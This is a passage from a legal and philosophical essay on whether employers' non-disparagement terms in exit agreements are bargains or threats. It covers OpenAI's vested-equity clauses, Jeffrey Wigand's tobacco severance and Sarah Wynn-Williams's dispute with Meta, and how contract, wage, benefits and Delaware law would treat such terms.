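Gizmodo concluded that the leaked papers "suggest Altman did know", but his signature alone does not support that conclusion. Chief executives sign many long contracts and often rely on lawyers to tell them what matters, so Altman may never have looked at page 51. If he did, he would have read that staff had to sign a release of claims to keep their units, but not that the release also stopped them from criticising the company. To know that, he would have needed to see the release or hear about it from someone else.

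Much depends on what Altman meant by "this". If he meant that he did not know staff could lose vested units for failing to sign a release, he was denying knowledge of something he had formally approved. His defence would have to be that he didn't read it or didn't take it in. If he meant that he did not know OpenAI was using the condition to obtain promises of silence, the company agreement doesn't contradict him. It would look much worse for him if he knew that departing staff routinely made such promises, because people seldom agree to lifelong silence for nothing and he would have had good reason to ask what they were getting in return.

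Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the company agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer the question.

Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took back any vested equity, has held up better. Piper's reports do not identify anyone whose vested units the company cancelled. Outsiders could not easily have checked, since the people who had signed were bound to secrecy. But a former employee who had lost millions of dollars by refusing to sign would have been free to complain and had a reason to. The claim doesn't cover people OpenAI threatened to exclude from tender offers.

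Some former staff did not believe Altman. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk accuses the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, attached a declaration stating that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit practices (Fortune, 2025). As a former OpenAI researcher, Markov could testify to what Altman told the staff. It is harder for a colleague to establish that Altman knew it was false, and Markov may have inferred this from the same signatures that Piper published. He had also moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

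The case came to trial in 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its themes. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he had to answer accusations of being a prolific liar. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She said he had not been telling the truth.

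Murati's testimony makes it easier to believe that Altman would mislead colleagues when it suited him. But it concerned a safety review, so it is weak evidence about whether he had read a particular contract clause or knew what was in the release. Emails about drafting the release would be far more useful, as would an account from whoever decided to put the vested units in its first paragraph.

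## When an exit payment is a bargain and when it is a threat

OpenAI could have openly offered departing staff cash for the same promises. Many employers do this, and there is a good case for allowing it.

### The case for paying for silence

In one version, Dana's company offers her $30,000 never to criticise it. If she has no wish to criticise it, she gets the money for nothing, and if she does, she can turn it down. A law banning the deal for her own good would cost her $30,000 to protect a freedom she could have kept by saying no.

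The company also has legitimate reasons to want an agreement. Fighting a false accusation in a defamation case is expensive because the company usually has to prove that the statement was false, and a trial repeats the accusation in public. If the company says a dismissed employee was bad at the job, it risks another lawsuit, even though that may be true. An employee looking for new work may want the company to stay silent just as much, so both sides may prefer to agree not to attack each other.

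Companies also worry about secrets. A confidentiality agreement protects these directly, but an engineer who publicly explains why a product is badly designed can hardly avoid describing the design. If she has promised not to criticise the product at all, she is less likely to reveal something confidential. Her former colleagues may also argue more frankly in meetings if they don't expect her to publish what they said.

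An employee with a serious grievance may gain the most from being able to sell her silence. Suppose a manager harassed Dana, and she would rather have money and privacy than a trial. Her silence is probably the most valuable thing she has to sell, and if the law stopped the company from buying it, the company would have less reason to settle. Critics usually reply that publicity might protect the manager's next victim. They may well be right, but that concerns the next victim's interests rather than Dana's.

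All of this assumes that Dana can refuse to sign and be no worse off than before. If the company instead makes her vested units depend on her signing, its defenders cannot say that it compensated her.

### How a payment becomes a threat

The argument against such terms has three premises:

1. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than they are entitled to be.
2. A departing employee is entitled to the pay, benefits and equity they have already earned or been promised.
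3. The company will withhold some of these unless the employee promises to keep quiet.

If all three are true, the company is making a threat, even if its letter is polite. Calling the threat an offer doesn't change it, since a robber could also say he is offering to spare someone's life in exchange for a wallet.

Most modern discussion of the first premise starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick compared a person's situation after a proposal with what would have happened in the normal course of events, which philosophers call the baseline. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse than the baseline, and an offer if it only adds a better option.

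But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and then offers to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. This looks like an offer compared with an ordinary day, but it is a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is usually the one the recipient of the proposal would prefer, so the slave faces a threat.

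Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* relied more heavily on rights. In his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person with less than the proposer owes them. People who disagree about whether something is a threat therefore often disagree about what someone was owed. The definition doesn't settle those disagreements, but it does identify the question for an exit agreement, whether an employee who refuses to sign would get less than the company owes them.

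A company can't turn a threat into an offer by making it to everyone who leaves, as Nozick's slave example shows. OpenAI's contracts made units lapse unless departing staff signed a release, so a defender could say that lapsing was the normal course of events and that OpenAI was offering to save the units. But the staff had already worked for them, as Altman acknowledged.

A better defence is that staff accepted the condition when they accepted the equity, so an employee who refused to sign got what the contract provided.

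This answer works for a release of legal claims, but not for a ban on criticism, which the equity papers never mentioned. OpenAI could point to the phrase that let it reject any release it found unacceptable. But if staff agreed to lifelong silence by accepting that phrase, they also agreed to hand back half their units if OpenAI wrote that into the release, and nobody would accept that they had agreed to that.

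The defence would be much stronger for a company that stated the condition plainly. Suppose a recruit can choose between $2 million of units that she will lose if she ever criticises the company and $1.9 million of unconditional equity from a rival. If she takes the conditional units, she has knowingly sold her silence for $100,000. She has made a bargain, though she may misjudge what she will want to say in ten years.

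Brown & Williamson's case is harder because the company claimed that Wigand had broken his first agreement. If he had kept it, the company owed him his severance and insurance, and making them depend on a stricter promise was a threat. If he had broken it, the company was entitled to sue him, and the stricter promise could be seen as a settlement, which people often accept on terms they dislike.

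But telling a colleague about one's pay does an employer little harm. If the harm came to $5,000, Brown & Williamson could fairly have asked Jeffrey Wigand for $5,000. Instead it put his whole severance package at stake to get a much broader promise of silence. That looks like a threat even if the company was right that he had breached his agreement.

Wertheimer thought a threat coerces only if the person has no acceptable alternative to giving in. Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have had one, since he refused to sign and said his family was doing fine. Wigand could have refused and fought the case in court, but his daughter needed expensive care every day in the meantime. OpenAI made the plainer threat, but Brown & Williamson came closer to leaving someone without a real choice.

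Desperation alone does not turn an offer into a threat. If Brown & Williamson had owed Wigand nothing and had offered him two years of health cover for his silence, he might have found it just as hard to refuse, but refusing would have left him no worse off. One could still accuse the company of exploiting his child's illness to buy his silence for too little. Perhaps it should then have paid him more, whereas a company that is withholding someone's own money should hand it over.

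### People who never agreed

A bargain that is fair to Dana can still harm people who had no say in it. Suppose she knows her company's product has a dangerous fault, and 10,000 customers would each pay $50 to learn about it. The information is worth $500,000 to them, but the company can buy her silence for $30,000 because the customers don't know there is any information to buy.

The problem gets worse as the information becomes more important, since a company will usually pay more to hide a dangerous product than a mediocre one. A payment of $300,000 would be fairer to Dana than $30,000 but worse for the customers, because she would be more likely to accept it and stay silent.

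This objection justifies exempting certain subjects, or reports to certain people, from promises of silence, but it doesn't justify banning all payments for such promises. The public loses little if Dana never describes her chief executive's temper, and some of what former employees might reveal would embarrass colleagues who have done nothing wrong. The objection also has no bearing on whether the company threatened anyone, since smokers would have had an interest in hearing from Wigand even if Brown & Williamson had paid him generously for his silence.

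### What speaking would cost

An agreement discourages someone from speaking more strongly when they could lose more money and when that money stays at risk for longer. Suppose two former employees have promised not to criticise the company. One is due severance of $25,000 a month for 18 months, or $450,000 in all, and the other holds $2 million of vested units.

This calculation assumes that a company that enforces the promise stops all the remaining severance or cancels all the units, but cannot recover money already paid or claim damages. It excludes tax and interest. The expected loss from speaking is then the chance of enforcement multiplied by what the person still has to lose.

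| Chance of enforcement | Severance, first day ($450,000 left) | Severance, after 12 months ($150,000 left) | Severance, after 18 months | Vested units ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,500 | $1,500 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $45,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| 25% | $112,500 | $37,500 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $225,000 | $75,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A 22.5% chance of losing the units has the same expected cost as losing all the severance for certain. After a year, when only six payments remain, a 7.5% chance of losing the units has the same expected cost as losing those payments.

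The person on severance can also wait. Under these assumptions, speaking in the nineteenth month costs nothing. This fits with what Wigand told his CBS producer, that he could not talk until his package was complete. The person with units gains nothing by waiting, because if the units grow by 10% a year, they will be worth about $3.2 million after five years, and a 10% chance of losing them will mean an expected loss of $322,000 instead of $200,000.

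These averages understate the deterrent, because most people would rather pay $200,000 than take a 10% chance of losing nearly everything. Economists often model this caution by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so halving someone's wealth hurts equally whether they start with $2 million or $200,000.

Suppose the person with units has another $350,000 in savings, so that the units make up 85% of their wealth, the share Kokotajlo gave for his family. The certain loss that would be as bad as a 10% chance of losing the units is the x that solves this equation, in millions of dollars:

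ln(2.35 − x) = 0.9 × ln(2.35) + 0.1 × ln(0.35)

The answer is about $407,000, twice the expected loss. For the person on severance with the same savings, it is about $63,000 on the first day, compared with an expected loss of $45,000.

Medical needs can change this a great deal. Suppose that losing the severance also ends the family's health cover, and they must pay $6,000 a month for a child's care for 18 months, or $108,000 in total. At a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected loss rises to $55,800. For a family with $350,000 in savings, that risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $90,000. With $120,000 in savings, it is as bad as losing about $183,000, because enforcement would leave the family with only $12,000. A family with less than $108,000 could not pay for all the care, so their fear would be less about losing money than about the child going without treatment.

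Equity units that a holder can't sell won't cover this month's hospital bill, so losing them takes longer to cause hardship than losing severance or health benefits. Someone with a good salary can refuse to sign and live much as before, but a parent who depends on the severance may not be able to get by without it for even a few weeks.

The threat to equity weakens if the company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Dana then no longer depends on tender offers, because she can sell through a broker, usually after a lock-up of about six months during which staff and early investors agree not to sell. Once she has the money, the company would have to sue her to get it back. But before she can sell, the company may have to exchange her units for ordinary shares, and until it does, it may still be able to cancel them.

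### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Facebook had been publicly traded for five years when it dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. She says the company, now called Meta, had ways to make her sign, though she does not allege that it threatened any shares she already owned.

Wynn-Williams (2026) says in *Complaint*, the filing that opened her lawsuit against Meta, that her supervisor sexually harassed her and that Facebook fired her while she was gathering evidence against him. The company had already told her that its investigation found no misconduct by him. Meta said in a statement to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

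Two weeks after her dismissal, the former Meta employee signed a severance agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) mistakenly dates that promise to her hiring. The timing matters because a recruit who dislikes a term can take another job.

According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta says the whistleblower accepted a $780,000 payout. Nothing in her complaint suggests that Facebook already owed her this money. If it did not, the payout was an offer like Dana's $30,000, only much larger.

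The agreement covered more than the payout. Wynn-Williams says she had spent over $329,000 of her own money on work expenses, including luxury hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, and had to sign before she could claim it back. She says Facebook had already approved these expenses. Had it doubted some of them, agreeing to process them might have counted as a concession. A company that makes an employee promise silence to recover her own money is threatening her, whatever else it offers. She also says Facebook then repaid only about $18,000.

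Her health cover is harder to classify. She nearly died giving birth in 2016 and was still dealing with complications when Facebook dismissed her. She says she had to sign to keep cover for herself and her two children. COBRA would normally have let her buy the same cover without signing anything, but she would have had to pay the premiums without a salary. If Facebook was offering to pay them, that was a new benefit, though one she badly needed.

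She also lost 13,167 unvested share units, worth roughly $2.2 million at the August 2017 share price and, by her estimate, about $8 million in 2026. She does not say that signing would have restored them, so they don't seem to have been part of the exchange. But the loss is relevant to her argument that Facebook created her predicament by firing her unlawfully and then used it to get her signature.

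In "Coercive Wage Offers" (1981), the philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a kidnapper who takes a worker to an island and offers him a badly paid job there. The job is better than starving, but the worker has no better choice because the kidnapper took him there. If Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in retaliation, her position resembles the worker's, and the $780,000 should be compared with the job she should still have had. If it fired her for good reasons, that sum looks generous.

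If Facebook had repaid the expenses first and then offered the $780,000, it would have a strong case that the offer was a bargain, provided the dismissal was lawful. Because it tied the two together, refusing would have cost her money that, by her account, the company already owed her. The package therefore looks like a large offer with a smaller threat attached. It is hard to say whether she would have signed for the payout alone.

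She agreed to a very broad ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The clause allowed good-faith opinions in her later work, but only if they were not disparaging. In return, Facebook promised not to issue disparaging statements about her.

Meta is now claiming $50,000 for each breach, plus other damages. After 16 breaches she would owe $800,000, more than the whole payout, so she could end up far worse off than if she had never signed.

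In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that describes harassment at Facebook and the company's efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta went to arbitration, as her severance agreement provided, and asked for an emergency order. She did not attend the hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to an email address she no longer used. Her publisher, Macmillan, attended and argued that the severance agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025).

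The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, decided he had no power over Macmillan, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. But he found that Meta was likely to win its claim against Wynn-Williams, and he barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, whether or not she believed her statements were true. Meta told KQED that it had acted because the allegations were false and defamatory, but its claim did not require it to prove them false.

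The order has also affected her public appearances. In March 2026 Meta asked for penalties of $1,500 for each alleged violation, citing events in Britain at which, she says, she never mentioned Meta or her memoir. In May she appeared on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, but did not speak. She says Meta then asked for further penalties, partly because other panellists were critics of the company.

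On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in a federal court in California. According to Fortune (2026), Meta replied that she had broken her agreement and written a book full of inaccuracies. She says Meta broke the agreement first, by not repaying her expenses, and broke it again in March 2025, when a spokesman said publicly that the company had fired her for toxic behaviour. Meta could answer that her publisher had already announced the book by then.

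She also relies on Meta's announcements, which she says she took to mean that she could speak. In 2018 the company said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and in 2022 it told shareholders that it did not require non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff discussing workplace conduct. But the 2022 statement was about employment agreements, and Meta could argue that it did not cover a severance agreement from 2017. Much of the book is also about subjects other than workplace conduct, such as China.

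Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, asked the judge to cancel the arbitrator's order and halt the arbitration. She argued that the order violated her right to free speech, and that a federal law on sexual harassment disputes entitled her to stay out of arbitration. Both sides had argued before the judge by late August 2026. According to Law360, Meta said there that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the $780,000. She did not ask the judge to decide in the motion whether she signed under duress, which is a separate claim in the same lawsuit.

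The arbitrator now handling the case had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026. On 4 December Wilkins still described her as under the order, so it seems neither the judge nor the arbitrator had lifted it by then.

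## Whether contract and wage law would enforce the terms

An unfair agreement can still bind the person who signed it, and whether it does depends mostly on state law. Wigand and Brown & Williamson were in Kentucky. Many of OpenAI's staff worked in California, but they held their units through Aestas, a Delaware company. Judges in all three states consult the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't law, but it is a fair guide to how a court would reason.

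No court has ruled on OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, and none reached a final decision on whether Wigand's second agreement bound him. Brown & Williamson sued him again in November 1995, then dropped the case in 1997 as part of a proposed settlement between the tobacco industry and the states.

### What each company gave in return

Under section 73 of the Restatement, a company that does only what it already owed gives no consideration for a new promise, unless the two sides honestly disputed what it owed. Dropping a legal claim counts as consideration under section 74, even if the claim would have failed in court, provided that its validity was in fact uncertain or the person dropping it believed it might succeed.

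Wigand's second agreement fits section 74 fairly well. Brown & Williamson had accused him of breaking the first agreement, he had apparently talked to a colleague about his package, and the company dropped its suit when he signed. Courts rarely ask whether a settlement was a good deal, so it wouldn't matter that the conversation did the company little harm. To defeat the agreement on this ground, Wigand would have had to show that the company didn't believe in its claim. The Justice Department's interest in him suggests the company had another motive for suing, but its claim could still have been valid.

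It is less clear that Brown & Williamson could stop paying Wigand while the suit went on. Ordinarily only a serious breach excuses the other side from performing, and telling one colleague about severance sounds minor. But the breach need not be serious if the contract made secrecy an express condition of payment. The 2023 lower-court opinion in Ainslie v. Cantor Fitzgerald, on the Delaware Courts website, explains that the parties can make even a trivial event a condition. In an example it takes from a legal treatise, someone who has promised to act on receiving $5.01 need not act for $5. Press accounts describe Wigand's first agreement without quoting it, so it is hard to tell whether it made secrecy a condition of payment.

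The decisions closest to OpenAI's release support opposite conclusions. One concerns Douglas Chertok, a stockholder in SWN Communications, which OnSolve bought in 2017 for $250 million. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Conditioning Merger Consideration on Execution* (2026), by the law firm Troutman, explains that OnSolve would not pay for his shares until he signed a 13-page release of all his claims. He refused and sued nearly three years later. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that OnSolve had broken its contract with him and awarded him $498,558 plus interest.

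OnSolve's lawyer had more or less conceded the point at trial: "I read Cigna. We can't impose a release on the guy." In Cigna v. Audax (2014), the same court had refused to enforce a release because the merger agreement didn't mention it and the stockholders got nothing extra for signing. That release sounds a lot like OpenAI's non-disparagement clause. But OnSolve's concession makes Chertok's case a weaker precedent. Chertok had also never consented to the merger, whereas OpenAI's staff had signed contracts that required a release of claims.

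The decision that favours OpenAI came in a case between Brad Ainslie and the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Ainslie was a partner in the firm and ran Asian equities at its Hong Kong affiliate until he left in 2011. The partnership agreement let the firm withhold his payments until he released all his claims "in a form and substance satisfactory" to its managing partner. OpenAI's contract used almost the same phrase. Ainslie was fighting the Hong Kong affiliate in court and wouldn't sign a release, and the judge let Cantor Fitzgerald keep the first instalment of his money.

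So OpenAI could probably insist on a release of claims, but not necessarily on silence. Cantor Fitzgerald had asked Ainslie to give up claims and to let it deduct debts it said he owed, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the release restricted what he could say. Ainslie also cited no legal authority for his position, so a better-argued case might have gone differently.

Suppose Dana's contract lets her keep her 2,000 units if she signs a general release of claims that the company finds acceptable. After leaving, she submits a release of all her claims, but the company rejects it because it doesn't include a promise never to criticise the company. If "acceptable" lets the company add any promise it likes, she hasn't met the condition. If it only lets the company check that she has properly given up her claims, she has met it, and the company owes her the units whether or not she stays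 quiet. On that second reading, a colleague who signed a release containing the promise got nothing in return for it.

The narrower reading is better because the contract described a release of claims, and American courts generally require a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. Delaware allows a limited liability company's agreement to remove many duties, but not this duty of good faith.

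Under section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release can extinguish a claim without new consideration. Dana's colleague might therefore have lost her right to sue over, say, an unpaid bonus, but remained free to criticise the company.

### Duress and public policy

Under section 175 of the Restatement, a person can cancel a contract if they agreed to it because of an improper threat by the other side that left them no reasonable alternative. Section 176 defines improper threats as threats to commit a crime or a civil wrong, to bring criminal charges, to sue in bad faith, or to break an existing contract in violation of the duty of good faith. If the resulting deal is unfair, the definition also covers threats that would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making them, and other uses of power for illegitimate ends.

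A California case, Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development (1984), shows how the test works when someone withholds money. A developer owed an excavation contractor about $72,000 and made a final offer of $50,000. The contractor could have refused and sued for the full amount, but it would have gone bankrupt before the case ended, so it took the money and signed a release. The court let it recover the rest of the debt.

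Wigand could have made a similar argument. If the company had no right to stop his pay and insurance, its threat to withhold them was improper, and a family can't put off a child's daily medical care until a trial. But a judge would have asked what savings he had after earning $300,000 a year for several years, whether he could have bought the insurance through COBRA, and why he didn't seek an emergency order restoring it. The confusion over whether the company stopped the benefits would also have hurt his case.

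OpenAI's staff had better evidence of a threat, since the company had put it in writing. If their contracts required only a release of claims, OpenAI was threatening to break those contracts unless they promised more. They would have had more trouble showing that they had no reasonable alternative. They couldn't have sold the units immediately anyway, so during a two-year lawsuit they might have missed a chance to sell but probably wouldn't have lost their homes. A court could have restored the units or awarded their value afterward. An employee who needed money from the next tender offer to pay a tax bill would have had a stronger case than one with a new job and a comfortable salary.

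The employee's declaration in the release that they were signing without duress would have been weak evidence that there was none, because if OpenAI had obtained the signature by an improper threat, it had obtained the declaration the same way.

Delay would have been a bigger problem. Someone who wants to cancel a contract for duress must act reasonably soon after the pressure ends, and usually has to return what they gained. Wigand accepted payments until March 1995 and sat for the CBS interview in August. He could have argued that the pressure lasted as long as the payments, and that he did not have to return money the company already owed him. Someone who left OpenAI in 2020 and never objected would have had a weaker claim, though they could have argued that the threat to their equity had never ended.

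Staff might also have argued misrepresentation. A person can cancel a contract if they signed it because of a false statement about something important and were justified in relying on that statement. OpenAI told one departing employee that they had to sign the agreement within seven days, although the equity contract allowed 60. If the employee signed because of that message, they had a decent argument. OpenAI would have pointed to the paragraph in which the employee denied relying on anything its representatives said, but California courts generally don't accept such a paragraph as a defense to fraud.

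Under the public policy defence in Section 178, a court will refuse to enforce a term if a statute forbids it or if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The judge weighs what the parties were entitled to expect and what they would lose without enforcement against the strength of the policy, whether refusing to enforce the term would serve it, and how serious and deliberate any misconduct was.

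This was probably Wigand's best defence, because he had specific information to give the public about a product that was killing people. Courts also often enforce only the part of a contract that causes no harm, so Brown & Williamson might have kept the right to protect the recipe for a tobacco blend but lost any right to hide a dangerous additive.

The public policy defence would have been less reliable for a former OpenAI employee. Judges look for public policy mainly in statutes and earlier decisions, and in early 2024 there was little American law on how carefully a company must develop AI. A former employee who reported a crime to the authorities would have had strong arguments and some protection under whistleblower statutes, but one who told a newspaper that the leadership seemed reckless, without alleging that anyone had broken the law, would have needed the judge to recognise a fairly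 new policy.

### Whether vested units are wages

California Labor Code section 206.5 bars an employer from requiring a worker to release a claim for wages due unless it has paid those wages. Breaking the rule is a misdemeanour, and the release is void. If Dana's company held back $4,000 of undisputed salary until she signed, her release of that claim would be void. In Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix (2009), a California appeals court allowed employers to settle genuine disputes over wages, but OpenAI had no dispute with most of the people who left.

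It is unclear whether profit participation units are wages. The Labor Code's definition covers "all amounts for labor performed", however the parties calculate them. The units seem to fit that definition, because OpenAI granted them as a large part of its staff's pay and staff earned them by working.

But in 1999 a federal appeals court held, in IBM v. Bajorek, that stock options were not wages under the same definition, because they were rights to buy shares, not "amounts" of money. IBM was trying to recover more than $900,000 in option gains from a man who had joined a competitor. OpenAI's units weren't options, but they were also uncertain in value, and they came from a holding company rather than directly from the employer.

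Employers and employees can both cite the California Supreme Court's decision in Schachter v. Citigroup (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, had taken part of his pay as discounted Citigroup shares, under a plan that cancelled them if he resigned within two years. He resigned and sued for the pay he had put into them. The court treated this kind of incentive pay as wages, but ruled against him because an employee earns it only by meeting its conditions, and he had left before the two years were up.

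OpenAI's staff had stayed long enough, so they could argue that they had met the condition Schachter failed to meet and had earned their units. OpenAI could reply that signing a release was one more condition. But if that were right, an employer could avoid section 206.5 by writing the release into the pay plan, and the section would have little effect.

OpenAI could also have argued that it had already paid these wages by issuing the units, so nothing was due when it asked for a release. But section 221 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to take back wages it has paid, and cancelling the units would appear to do that. No California court has decided whether the units were wages, but if they were, OpenAI faced a legal problem whether or not it had already paid them.

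An employee who won under section 206.5 might still not have been free to speak. The section covers releases of wage claims, so a judge could strike the release and leave the non-disparagement promise in place. The employee would then have had to challenge the promise separately, probably for lack of consideration.

### When federal benefits law applies

Wigand worried more about health benefits than about wages or equity. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans and many severance plans. Workers covered by those plans can sue in federal court for benefits due under the plan, and ERISA displaces most state-law claims about those benefits.

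Brown & Williamson's health plan was almost certainly an ERISA plan, but Wigand's severance is harder to classify. In Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a one-off severance payment after a factory closed didn't create an ERISA plan, because paying it required no ongoing administration. Courts have disagreed about packages negotiated with a single executive. If Wigand's severance wasn't part of an ERISA plan, he would have sued for it under Kentucky contract law.

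Section 510 of ERISA would have been hard for Wigand to use. It forbids employers to punish people for using their rights under a benefit plan, or to act against them to stop them from gaining such rights. It would have fitted well if Brown & Williamson had dismissed Wigand to avoid paying for his daughter's care, but the company seems to have used the insurance to control what he said. Talking about severance isn't a right under a health plan, and he would have had to prove that interfering with his benefits was a purpose of the company's conduct, when it looks more like a means of keeping him quiet.

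A simpler claim for the promised benefits would probably have served him better. ERISA generally doesn't stop employers from reducing health or severance benefits, so he would have had to rely on whatever the plan and his contract guaranteed until March 1995. The company had less control over his right to buy health insurance under COBRA, which it could not lawfully have denied him for discussing his pay.

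ERISA would have given OpenAI's staff little protection. It normally doesn't cover equity that a company grants as incentive pay, and OpenAI's exit letter included no promise to keep paying for health insurance in return for silence.

### How long an employee has to consider a release

The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 protects workers aged 40 or over who give up claims of age discrimination. An employer seeking such a waiver must usually give the worker at least 21 days to consider it, or 45 if it makes the offer to a group, and another seven days to change their mind. It must write the waiver clearly, mention the federal age discrimination law by name, and advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer. It must also pay something beyond what the worker is already due.

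The US Supreme Court applied these rules strictly in Oubre v. Entergy Operations (1998). Dolores Oubre had signed a release in return for $6,258 in severance, but her employer had given her only 14 days to consider it and no time to change her mind after signing. The Court let her sue for age discrimination without first repaying the money.

Wigand was 50 in 1993, old enough for these rules to apply. If either of his agreements waived age discrimination claims, Brown & Williamson had to follow the rules, although shorter limits apply when someone settles an age discrimination lawsuit. Breaking the rules would have preserved his right to sue for age discrimination, but it would not have released him from a promise to keep the company's secrets.

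The same limitation applies to OpenAI. Seven days was too short for a valid waiver of age claims by anyone over 40, unless the company used a different form for older staff. A 45-year-old researcher could therefore have signed the release and still sued over age discrimination, but the Act would not have lifted the ban on criticism.

A separate California rule, in force since 2022, gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about many kinds of separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was just long enough, because seven calendar days normally contain five business days. But five business days is only the minimum, and it is less clear whether seven days was reasonable for papers this complicated.

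### Delaware's case for enforcing forfeitures

OpenAI's best legal argument comes from Delaware, where courts are unusually willing to hold people to the contracts they sign. The leading case involved Ainslie and five other former Cantor Fitzgerald partners. The firm had agreed to pay them part of what it owed them over four years, on condition that they didn't compete with it. They all joined competitors within a year or so, and the firm withheld between nearly $100,000 and more than $5 million from each.

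The partners won in the Court of Chancery, which decided the case without a trial. The judge found the restrictions absurdly broad and gave the example of a Hong Kong broker who moves to Europe and becomes an accountant. The broker could lose his deferred money if his new employer served the wrong client.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024. Traynor (2024) wrote for the court in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* that judges should enforce such terms between sophisticated parties "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances". A ban on competing can put someone out of work, because a court can order them to leave a job, whereas a forfeiture term lets them take the job if they give up the money. Courts that accept this reasoning, which lawyers call the employee choice doctrine, do not ask whether the forfeiture is reasonable.

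Robert Rutledge was a much less obvious candidate for that treatment. He managed a Florida plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a base salary of $109,000. He had agreed to return his company stock, or whatever he had sold it for, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. When he did, LKQ demanded the hundreds of thousands of dollars he had received from selling eight years of stock awards.

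Rutledge argued that the doctrine should apply only to partnerships. Writing for the same court, Seitz (2024) rejected that argument in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* and held that the doctrine applied even though LKQ was reclaiming benefits Rutledge had already received. Schlueter and Donovan report in *Seventh Circuit Rules Forfeiture-for-Competition Clauses Under Delaware Law Enforceable* that the federal appeals court that had asked for Delaware's opinion then enforced the clause. So when Altman wrote that vested equity was vested equity, full stop, he was promising more than Delaware law requires.

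Another Delaware decision gave employees a possible defense against such terms for about eleven months. North American Fire fired an executive named Doorly for cause in December 2023. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that he automatically lost his vested and unvested units. The company then sued to enforce promises he had made in return for them. In March 2025 the Court of Chancery dismissed its claims because the units were all he had received for those promises and the company had taken them back.

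The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 3 February 2026. If it had stood, OpenAI could have cancelled a critic's units or enforced the critic's promise of silence, but not both. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026), the court held that judges must assess consideration as of the day the parties make the contract. The units counted as consideration even though Doorly might never have made any money from them, and the case went back to the lower court.

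The reversal is of limited help to OpenAI. Doorly received new units on the day he made his promises, whereas departing OpenAI staff already held their units when they promised not to criticise the company. If a judge looks at what the staff received that day, the judge may well find that they received nothing new.

It is also uncertain how far cases about competition apply to criticism. Traynor's opinion relied partly on the fact that forfeiture doesn't deprive the public of a worker's services, since the worker can still take the new job. Forfeiture for criticism, however, may deprive the public of information that nobody else will provide. OpenAI's release also let the company ask a court for an injunction, so silence was a binding promise as well as a condition of keeping equity. The restriction also lasted much longer, since Rutledge had to avoid competitors for nine months, while OpenAI's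 staff had to avoid criticising the company for life.

However, a judge could reason the other way. Courts have long distrusted non-competition clauses because they restrict trade, but they have no equally long tradition of distrusting non-disparagement clauses. Someone who agrees not to disparage a former employer can still earn a living. Cantor Fitzgerald's partners had also promised not to disparage the firm to the media, and breaking that promise could cost them money too. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether that promise was enforceable, because all six had competed.

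Notice is probably the more important difference. The Cantor Fitzgerald partners and Rutledge had signed contracts that stated what they would lose and why. The doctrine assumes an informed choice, which OpenAI's staff could not make from their equity papers.

OpenAI might not have been able to rely on Delaware law anyway. Section 925 of California's Labor Code limits when an employer can make Californian staff give up the protection of California law as a condition of employment, unless the employee's own lawyer took part in the negotiations. California courts have long refused to enforce forfeitures that punish competition, and Traynor listed two of their decisions among those taking the opposite view. But the courts based that refusal on a statute protecting the right to work, so it wouldn't automatically extend to forfeitures that punish criticism.

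### The likely outcome for each agreement

These are predictions, and fairly uncertain ones. OpenAI's release also sent disputes to a private arbitrator, whose legal mistakes a court can seldom correct.

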